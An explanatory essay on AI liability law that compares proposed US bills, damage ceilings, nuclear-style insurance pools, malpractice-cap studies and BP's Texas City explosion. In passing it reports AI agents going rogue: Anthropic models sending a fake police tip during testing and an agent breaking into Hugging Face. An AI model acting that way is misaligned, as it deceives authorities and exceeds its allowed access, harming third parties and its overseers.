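In autumn 2026 the White House backed lawsuits as a way to keep AI safe. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

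On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". Anthropic had just revealed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. The task force didn't say what would happen to a company that disobeyed, or who would receive any money.

Relying on existing law makes sense only if it makes developers pay. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show for an agent acting on its own, and courts have few precedents for dividing blame between a developer and the business that used its model. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. For such harms q would be zero, which no multiplier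 can make up for.

Several members of Congress want to fill the gap. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. A year later Hawley joined Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on a second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Graham (2026) describes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026.

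Another discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, has one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is probably the plan that Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Outside Congress, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model product liability bill for states.

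| Proposal | When the developer would owe money | Whose harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | It was careless about design or warnings, broke an express promise, or distributed a defective and unreasonably dangerous system | Anyone the system harms |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills | Victims of hacking |
| CLAIM Act draft | Its agent caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Third parties |
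| SAFE AI Act draft | Its model took unintended actions against others | Third parties |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Its model was defective | Anyone the model harms |

All five proposals tie what a developer owes to harm, and none is known to charge per user. A developer with more users would owe more only if its model harmed more people or a court expected more care from it. The CLAIM Act and SAFE AI drafts seem aimed at victims such as Hugging Face. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Trahan's draft as making it easier for third parties to sue. A chatbot user's family would probably get more help from the AI LEAD Act, which explicitly covers emotional distress as well as death, physical injury and financial loss.

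How much Hawley and Murphy's bill would add depends on its liability standard. Stanciuc describes a test of reasonable limits, which sounds like negligence. But Roll Call reports that when Hawley announced the bill, he spoke of making developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Under that standard, a developer with 100 million users could skip the $10 million fix and owe nothing if it hadn't noticed the danger. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes.

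The AI LEAD Act goes into the most detail. It would let injured people sue individually or as a class, and would also let state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue. Like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, the bill would let a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of the specific defect. If the developer was insolvent, victims could sue the deployer instead. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, Durbin says that letting victims sue will force companies to develop their products with safety in mind.

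The bill's strict liability rule, however, applies only to systems that were defective "at the time of sale or distribution", so it might not cover a worm that escaped from a model still in testing. Ramakrishnan similarly lists internal use of models among the things product liability may not cover. The bill also lets the US attorney general seek civil penalties but doesn't specify how large they should be or what to multiply them by. If Congress passed it as written, federal judges could face the same arguments about counting that divided the two New Mexico juries.

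The Future of Life Institute's bill would settle some arguments about who is to blame. A developer would count as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else had substantially altered it. According to the institute's summary, a company could never defend itself by saying that the model "acted on its own". Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, which normally means a victim can collect the full amount from any one of them and leave the companies to divide the cost. The institute has also written a companion bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

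Congress has passed none of the four federal proposals. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Both the AI LEAD Act and the institute's bill would restrict contracts that protect developers from liability, and the AI LEAD Act would not cap damages.

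## The case for a ceiling on what a developer can owe

The AI LEAD Act would let victims recover all the damages they could prove, however large the total. Supporters of a ceiling think this would scare off the insurers and investors whose money would have to pay those victims. They argue that if the law capped what a developer could owe, the developer could buy insurance up to the cap and stay in business after a bad verdict.

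Lawmakers have put ceilings on different kinds of payments. Many US states limit what a patient can collect for pain and suffering after a medical mistake. Congress limits what the nuclear industry owes for one accident, and California limits the fine for an AI developer that breaks a safety-disclosure rule. A ceiling's effect on safety depends on which payment it limits and what the company has to do in return.

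### Insuring a loss of known size

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the conditions under which insurers have traditionally been willing to cover a risk, including a limit on the largest possible loss. An insurer can set that limit by writing a maximum into the policy. But the developer still owes whatever the policy doesn't cover, so its investors could lose their whole investment in one case. A legal ceiling at the policy's limit removes that danger. The ceiling doesn't help with risks that insurers won't cover at all, and some insurers now exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

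Combined with compulsory insurance, a ceiling might even make some developers more careful. The testing programme in the earlier example costs $10 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $5 billion failure, from 1% to 0.5%. A developer with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the tests reduce its expected payment by only $5 million a year, and it skips them. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because it can't pay all that it might owe.

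Now suppose the law caps liability at $5 billion and makes the developer insure the whole amount. If the premium equaled the expected loss, a developer that skipped the tests would pay $50 million a year, and one that ran them would pay $25 million.

| Rule for a developer with $1 billion in assets | Saved each year by testing | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling and no insurance | $5 million | No |
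| $5 billion ceiling, all of it insured | $25 million | Yes |
| $500 million ceiling, all of it insured | $2.5 million | No |

The improvement in the second row comes from the compulsory insurance. The ceiling helps because an insurer that has to cover everything the developer owes then knows the most it could pay. But the ceiling must be at least $2 billion, because below that the tests would save the developer less than they cost. The insurer must also be able to tell whether the developer runs the tests.

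Investors argue that a ceiling keeps the market open to small companies. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warns of a "liability cartel" in which only rich incumbents can survive lawsuits. The firm recommends that lawmakers consider limits on damages and a deadline for suing after a product's release. It would also drop joint and several liability, so that each defendant would pay only for its own share of the fault.

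Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which would be worth more if they owed less in damages. The firm is open about having a stake, and says its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if unsafe products caused a public backlash. That gives it a reason to care about safety over those years, but no reason to want victims paid in full.

The argument about small companies also does little to support a flat ceiling. A start-up with $20 million can already lose no more than $20 million, because after that it is bankrupt. A $1 billion ceiling would hardly change its position, while a company worth $500 billion would gain a great deal of protection. To shield the start-up, the ceiling would have to be below $20 million, which would leave the victims of a serious failure with very little. A ceiling that rises with a company's revenue would fit the argument better.

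### Protection in exchange for audits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they accept outside oversight. By his account, scholars and judges expanded American tort law in the middle of the 20th century to make companies pay for the harm their products did. By the 1980s, vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers were among those struggling to buy insurance. Many states responded by limiting punitive damages and non-economic damages, which compensate for losses such as pain and suffering. Ball thinks these reforms made the system more predictable.

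He still finds it erratic, because juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and wasteful, because only about half the money awarded reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. The federal vaccine injury scheme, which replaces most lawsuits with an administrative claim, delivers an estimated 85% of its money to victims. New Mexico's two trials against Meta support his complaint about juries, since 37,500 unconscionable practices were counted in one and five in the other.

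Ball worries most about suits over misuse, in which someone uses a model to hurt a third party. He fears that a jury with no technical knowledge could set the first safety standard for the whole industry, during a race with China in which "every month matters". He points out that fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. He also asks whether a person who found a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence should pay for everything anyone later does with it.

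These comparisons seem weaker for a model the developer runs on its own computers. A phone company doesn't listen to calls and refuse the criminal ones, but a developer can train its model to turn down a request for a computer worm. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the jobs that only a developer can lead, but he would rather get that work done through audits than lawsuits.

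Under his plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose to join one, which would check it against those standards every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its private regulator withdrew the certificate.

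For misuse suits, this amounts to a ceiling of zero. If a malicious user built a worm with a certified model and did $10 billion of damage, the victims could sue the user, who almost certainly couldn't pay, but they would get nothing from a developer that had been merely careless. The protection would probably not cover a model that escaped from its developer's own tests, like the agent that broke into Hugging Face. Ball says few people would dispute that OpenAI should face liability for that.

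The plan therefore relies on audits to prevent the harm that lawsuits would have deterred, but developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would strip the protection from every developer that regulator had certified. The threat is strong, but carrying it out would also punish careful developers for their regulator's failings, and a commission might hesitate.

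Ball wrote the paper as a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private oversight of AI, and says the views are his own. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a related post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he suggests that developers might accept a central regulator in exchange for complete protection or "significant and unwavering limits on liability".

In the same essay, Ball concedes that liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to put such extreme costs out of their minds. If he is right, a ceiling gives up little deterrence against disasters, but preventing them then depends almost entirely on the duties that developers accept in return. He mentions the insurance system that covers American nuclear plants as another possible long-term solution for catastrophic risks.

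### How nuclear liability works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. The act now divides the cost of an accident into layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|---|
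| First | The insurers of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above | Nobody, unless Congress approves the money | Not fixed |

The first three rows add up to about $16.3 billion, which is the most the industry can owe. In return for this limit, owners must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

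According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million for the first layer in 2025, only 0.2% of the amount covered. Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident uses up the first. They then pay no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

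*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a similar system for AI, describes the top layer of coverage as the government's. For large reactors, the government has promised less than that. The Price-Anderson Act commits Congress only to considering whether victims need more help, so victims would bear any losses Congress declined to cover. The Act also doesn't specify where the money for more help would come from.

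The system worked well in its largest test so far. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million. No American accident has used up the first layer, so the ceiling remains untested.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan suggests how the ceiling might fail. Media reports put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion. Compensation for nearly half of the loss would then depend on a vote in Congress. Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay for the insurance they would need against the worst accidents. The industry, which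 has an obvious interest in keeping the limit, says it couldn't build new reactors without one.

### What Trout would copy for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that lawmakers should treat the largest AI accidents much as Congress treats nuclear ones. His proposal covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable for the harm up to a ceiling, would have to carry insurance, and would be the only company victims could sue. Limiting claims to one company reduces legal costs and keeps a single accident from hitting several insured companies at once.

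Trout's main defence of the ceiling is that bankruptcy already imposes one. He would set the legal limit well above what the developer could pay from its own funds and make insurance cover the difference, as in the second row of the table on testing. He also doubts that a very high limit improves safety further. He suggests that above something like $200 billion, developers would do less rather than take more care. He offers no measurements to support that figure, which is twelve times the nuclear ceiling.

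Compulsory insurance might also correct for the overconfidence that worried van der Merwe and colleagues, because the premium developers pay would depend on the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations with the owners. Trout expects AI insurers to do similar work, because they would have so few past disasters to learn from that they would need to study how the models could fail.

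He draws a second lesson from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. When one company did not act on its warnings about a plant, the institute took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Reactor owners have good reason to watch one another because they could all lose money and public trust if one plant has an accident.

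That reason might be even stronger in AI, which has far fewer companies at the frontier. If five developers shared a second layer of $15 billion, each could owe $3 billion for another's mistake. But a pool of five developers is more fragile than a pool of 95 reactors. The developer that caused the disaster might be bankrupt, and a flaw common to several companies' models could put the others in financial trouble at the same time.

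Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as an accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over which "AI incidents" insurance should cover. A release of radiation is relatively easy to recognise, but a wave of fraud might involve dozens of models and thousands of ordinary criminals. A computer worm could also do much of its damage abroad, where a limit set by Congress wouldn't bind the courts.

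Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, accepts that private insurers can't cover everything and proposes that the government insure the rest, charging developers fees that rise with the risk. The fees would help pay for research on reducing that risk. He prefers this to Weil's proposal for punitive damages for near misses, partly because courts might struggle to find small harms that reliably signal an uninsurable danger. His scheme has a similar weakness, since the government would have to put a price on a disaster that has never happened.

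If the government charged too little for its guarantee, the scheme could make things worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a badly designed government guarantee creates "severe moral hazard", in which developers take more risks because taxpayers will cover the losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that the government require security measures, transparency and perhaps premiums in return for its guarantee. The nuclear system has made the government a modest profit so far, but a single large accident could turn that into a loss.

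### Ceilings already in force

The first American laws on frontier AI set much lower ceilings, and they limit fines instead of damages. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* only the state's attorney general can sue for them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois's SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, also limits the penalties for breaking its disclosure rules.

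Legislators in California and New York had considered larger sums. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The analysis lists the developer Anthropic among the bill's supporters, alongside labour and AI safety groups. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's original maximums as $10 million and $30 million.

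These penalties are tiny next to the harm the laws are meant to prevent. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, a thousandth of that damage threshold. The Act's disclosure penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who take in $1 million in less than 18 hours. A developer that expected an honest incident report to cost it a large customer might find it cheaper to stay silent and pay the penalty.

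But a developer could owe more than $1 million after a disaster. The fines are for breaking disclosure rules, and neither California's law nor New York's limits what injured people can win in ordinary tort suits. The RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. They could still sue for negligence, and a developer's failure to follow its own published framework would be useful evidence. The state could also claim more than one violation, which would bring back the arguments over how to count violations.

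The European Union's AI Act ties its maximum fines to company size. The fine for a prohibited practice, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of general-purpose models face up to €15 million or 3% for breaking the rules specific to those models. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* notes that New York's penalties are far below the 7% maximum. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 7% is $1.4 billion, and that maximum would double if its user base and revenue both doubled.

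Turnover is only a rough measure of reach, since a developer can have a huge audience and little income. But when authorities set a fine within the AI Act's ceiling, they must also consider, where appropriate, the number of people affected and the damage each suffered. For small companies, the ceiling is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover.

The EU is moving away from ceilings on compensation. Its 1985 Product Liability Directive allowed each member state to limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The limit had to be at least €70 million, and Germany chose €85 million. Such a limit would greatly benefit AI developers, because every user gets the same model. If a fault injured 100,000 people, a €70 million limit would leave €700 for each person.

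The replacement directive drops this option. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A developer that sells a defective model in Europe after that date will face no overall limit on what it owes injured people under the directive.

### What happened when states limited malpractice awards

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether ceilings make people less careful, because some American states introduced them while others didn't. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) studied the limits that Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted between 2003 and 2005 on non-economic damages for patients injured by medical mistakes. They measured how patient safety changed in these states and subtracted the change elsewhere over the same years to remove national trends.

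*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) describes a 2020 version of the study, which used hospital records from 31 states and 22 measures of preventable harm, such as complications after surgery. After the limits took effect, these harms rose by an estimated 16%, while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%. In the more cautious published version, Zabinski and Black report increases in "certain non-fatal" events and no clear change in deaths.

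Other researchers have mostly found that capping damages has no effect on the quality of care. *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) used a national survey of hospital discharges and found no decline in quality after states limited non-economic damages. Care did seem to improve when states expected doctors to meet a higher clinical standard. This suggests the legal definition of carelessness may matter more than the size of the award.

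In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability generally wasn't associated with better care. Of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link to liability. Needleman objects that many of the studies were too small to detect a real effect. He adds that the estimates in all but one of the tort reform studies pointed towards worse care when liability fell, though most weren't statistically significant. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, Sage and Underhill (2020) also suspect that combining small legal changes with other measures of liability made the review more likely to find no effect.

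*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), the newest review, covers more than 100 pieces of evidence. It concludes that limits on non-economic damages generally don't hurt patients, though it counts Zabinski and Black's result among the exceptions. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from limits on malpractice awards, supported the research. The review also finds that the limits increased the number of doctors in some places, which supports the claim that ceilings keep people in a risky business.

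Ceilings may restrain juries less than supporters hope. Sharkey (2005) studied malpractice verdicts from 22 states and found that ceilings on non-economic damages had no significant effect on total compensation. Lawyers may respond by proving larger economic losses, such as lost earnings, which the ceilings don't cover. The fall in payouts that Zabinski and Black measured doesn't necessarily contradict this, because total payouts also depend on how many patients sue and how many settle.

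Zabinski and Black's study should count for more than one result among many, because it is large and follows the same states before and after the change. It gives some reason to expect that a developer would take less care if it owed less. The many null results make the size of the effect uncertain, but they only partly support the case for ceilings. If hospitals ignore liability, limiting it doesn't reduce safety, but Trout's hope that developers will respond to the price of insurance also looks less plausible.

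The medical limits also apply to one part of one patient's claim, for injuries that hospitals see every year. A ceiling on liability for an AI disaster would limit the total owed to everybody, after an event of a kind the developer may never have seen. Ball's managers, who avoid thinking about catastrophes, might not react to the ceiling at all, but an insurer with $5 billion at stake probably would.

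## Which failures each structure pays a developer to prevent

The penalty a developer faces affects which faults it fixes first. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users can fail in two ways. Failure A is a mistake about tax deductions that costs 1 million users $2 each every year, or $2 million a year in total. Failure B is a bad update that makes the chatbot recommend dangerous doses of common drugs. It has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year, and it would injure 10,000 users at a cost of $2 million each. The harm would total $20 billion if it happened, which averages out to $20 million a year.

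Preventing either failure costs $10 million a year. This would avert $20 million a year in harm from failure B but only $2 million from failure A, so only B is worth preventing.

The table shows how much the developer should expect to pay each year under strict liability for each failure it doesn't fix. The developer buys a fix when the expected payment is more than $10 million. The last column adds the cost of those fixes to the harm that remains.

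| Rule | Expected payment for A | Expected payment for B | What the developer fixes | Fixes plus remaining harm, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per person affected | $1 billion | $10,000 | A only | $30 million |
| $1,000 per user exposed, charged when the fault shows | $100 billion | $100 million | Both | $20 million |
| Full harm | $2 million | $20 million | B only | $12 million |
| Full harm, but the developer has only $5 billion | $2 million | $5 million | Neither | $22 million |
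| Full harm, with a $1 billion ceiling | $2 million | $1 million | Neither | $22 million |

If liability is $1,000 per person affected, the developer fixes the tax mistake but not the drug dose errors. This is the most expensive outcome in the table, worse than fixing nothing, because the developer spends $10 million a year to prevent $2 million of harm and leaves the larger danger unfixed.

Raising the payment above $1,000 per person doesn't solve the problem. The developer would fix failure B only if it owed at least $1 million for each person affected, and it would then owe $1 trillion a year for failure A. In an average year A affects 100,000 times as many people as B, so no fixed sum per person would lead the developer to fix B alone.

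A charge for all 100 million users exposed would lead the developer to fix failure B, but the expected payment is five times the harm for B and 50,000 times the harm for A. A developer that wasn't sure its fixes would work might withdraw the chatbot. The charge also works only if the developer could pay it. A developer with only $5 billion in assets would face an expected payment of $5 million for failure B. It would fix A but not B, just as it would if the law charged per person affected.

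### How high a ceiling has to be

Charging for the full harm puts the two failures in the right order, but a $1 billion ceiling removes the reason to fix either. The developer will fix failure B only if the ceiling is high enough:

lowest useful ceiling = yearly cost of the fix ÷ fall in the yearly chance of failure

For failure B, the minimum is $10 million ÷ 0.001, or $10 billion, which is half the harm. The same formula gives the $2 billion minimum for the testing programme that halved a 1% risk. A ceiling under $2 billion would also make failure B look cheaper than failure A.

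A third failure, ten times rarer than B and ten times as harmful, would also have an expected harm of $20 million a year. It would be just as worth preventing, but the ceiling would have to be at least $100 billion to preserve the developer's full incentive. The American nuclear industry's limit of about $16.3 billion would be high enough for failure B but far too low for this one. Among failures with the same expected harm, a fixed ceiling weakens the incentive most for the rarest and most harmful ones.

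The developer's wealth has the same effect, so a developer with less than $10 billion won't fix failure B unless it must also insure against that failure. All these figures assume that the developer treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 billion like a certain cost of $5 million a year. Owners who dread bankruptcy might spend more on prevention, while managers who ignore the risk of disaster would spend less.

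### When a worse failure costs no more

Flat penalties cause a similar problem in criminal law. Stigler (1974) argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. Likewise, an attacker who faces execution for a minor assault has no further reason to stop short of murder. Economists call such a reason marginal deterrence. Stigler concludes that, to preserve it, both the penalty and the chance of punishment should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

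A charge of $1,000 per person likewise doesn't vary with the severity of the harm. A developer chooses how much to spend on limiting the damage from an accident, even though it doesn't choose to have the accident as a thief chooses to steal. Suppose monitoring can't prevent failure B but would catch it within an hour. The chatbot would still give 10,000 people dangerous advice, but a quick warning would cut the average loss from $2 million to $20,000. Monitoring would save $19.8 million a year for a developer that pays for harm, but nothing for one that pays per person affected.

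Craswell (1999) explains in *Deterrence and Damages* that a company facing a constant fine has one reason to behave better, which is to lower its chance of having to pay. Damages tied to the harm add a second reason, because the company also pays less when it does less damage.

Shavell (1989), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, shows that when penalties rise with harm, people whom the law fails to deter may choose less harmful acts. His result assumes that the authorities are equally likely to catch every kind of offender. If they can decide how hard to pursue each offence, he finds that equal penalties are best, presumably because they can pursue the worst offenders hardest. Harder pursuit wouldn't fix the flat charge here, because the expected payment of $10,000 for failure B already assumes that the authorities catch the developer every time.

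In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) study people who choose how far to take a harmful activity. They conclude that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. Their model isn't about accidents, but it suggests that charging nothing for failure A could be better than charging $1,000 per person.

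### What happens to work that nobody measures

In the table, the charge per user exposed gets both failures fixed. Its large penalty for failure A wastes money but doesn't reduce work on failure B. It could if the same engineers had to work on both. Suppose the developer has only enough safety staff to complete one fix a year. Fixing A saves the developer $100 billion and fixing B saves $100 million, so the staff fix A, even though B is the one they should fix.

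Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyse this problem as employers face it. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. Similarly, a factory worker who earns a fixed amount per item may make more items but of lower quality, or take poor care of the machines.

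In Holmstrom and Milgrom's mathematical model, an employee's tasks compete for the same limited attention. The employer sets a wage that can depend on measured results, and the employee then decides how to divide their effort among the tasks. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for the tasks that compete with it. In some cases the employer does best by paying a fixed wage, even if it can measure some results accurately and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus.

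For an AI developer, preventing failure A is the task that is easy to measure. Failure A produces a million cases a year, so the developer can tell within weeks whether a fix has worked. Failure B will probably produce no cases for centuries, whether or not anybody works on it. If Holmstrom and Milgrom's model applies, cutting the penalty for failure A could make failure B less likely, even if the penalty for B stays the same.

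An employer can divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong rewards and the harder-to-measure ones to someone else on a steadier wage. A developer could similarly have a separate team work only on catastrophic failures, with pay that doesn't depend on complaint rates. Employers can also restrict competing activities instead of paying people to avoid them.

The model fits less well if work to prevent one kind of failure also helps prevent the other. Engineers who investigate every wrong tax answer might discover the weakness that would later cause the dangerous drug advice. If so, a large penalty for common trivial failures would also help prevent rare severe ones.

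### How BP measured safety at Texas City

BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a low rate of ordinary injuries before an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. An instrument showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) put the financial losses at more than $1.5 billion.

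Safety engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which covers leaks, fires and explosions. BP mostly measured and rewarded personal safety. Cost targets made up 50% of the refinery's bonus plan and safety made up 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the plan was the rate of recordable injuries, which left out deaths. Three people died at the refinery in 2004, and BP still raised its bonuses. Staff also tracked equipment inspections and relief valve tests, but the results didn't affect anyone's bonus.

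After the explosion, an independent panel reviewed BP's five American refineries. It found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence" (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The panel added that other companies also measured process safety this way.

Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion found that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophes. According to the CSB, the consultants explained that personal safety counted for or against managers while they were in charge, but the consequences of skimping on maintenance might not come until someone else had taken over. Similarly, a manager who stays five years has a 99.5% chance of leaving before failure B happens.

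Texas City fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model only in part. In the model, an employee understands both tasks and neglects the one that doesn't pay. Some people at the refinery clearly understood the danger, and its 2005 safety plan included a warning that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". But a BP vice president said that executives had considered stepping in and decided not to because injury rates had improved. The executives seem to have trusted the wrong measure rather than knowingly neglected safety.

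Cost-cutting may also have mattered more than the attention to small injuries. BP sought budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and again in 2005, while much of the equipment was in disrepair. The panel didn't find enough evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety.

The case is stronger evidence against the idea that preventing small accidents also prevents large ones. In 2004 a safety programme at the refinery recorded 48,000 observations of workers' behaviour, but it didn't usually look at equipment or management. The CSB concluded that injury rates are useful for tracking frequent, minor accidents but are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. An AI developer could make BP's mistake by rewarding staff for reducing the share of bad replies and assuming that catastrophes were becoming less likely too.

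The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration had made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare disasters. After the explosion, it found 301 violations and fined BP $21 million, the agency's largest fine up to then. That was about $70,000 per violation and at most 1.4% of the losses.

BP's losses were more than 70 times the fine, yet the prospect of them hadn't made BP repair the refinery, which is a problem for supporters of harm-scaled liability. Such liability gives the company a reason to prevent disasters, but the managers who decide on maintenance may not share it unless their pay depends on prevention. The company would then need to base their pay on something it can measure before a disaster, such as overdue inspections or near misses. BP recorded near misses poorly. Of eight earlier incidents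 involving the system that vented the liquid, three didn't appear in any BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents.

### A dangerous model with few users

Failures A and B hurt a chatbot's own users, but a model can also endanger many people when few use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

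Anthropic shared access to the model with 11 named partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair such flaws. The company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year, according to Nolan (2026).

If 51 organisations each let 1,000 employees use Mythos Preview, a charge of $1,000 per user would come to $51 million. The same charge for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would come to $1.2 trillion. But criminals who stole Mythos Preview could attack people who weren't among its users. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year. If a stolen copy raised that by 1%, it would do $5 billion of damage a year, about 100 times the $51 million charge.

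Mythos Preview had few users because it was dangerous. In the system card, a technical report on the model, Anthropic says it did not make the model generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Under a charge per user, Anthropic would therefore owe less as the possible harm rose. The charge would reward Anthropic for restricting access, which was probably a good decision. But once access was restricted, it would give Anthropic little reason to spend more on protecting the model from theft or containing it during tests.

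In another passage from the system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far, meaning that it came closest to behaving as the company intended. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. A new model could therefore give fewer bad replies than its predecessor while its worst possible failure was more harmful.

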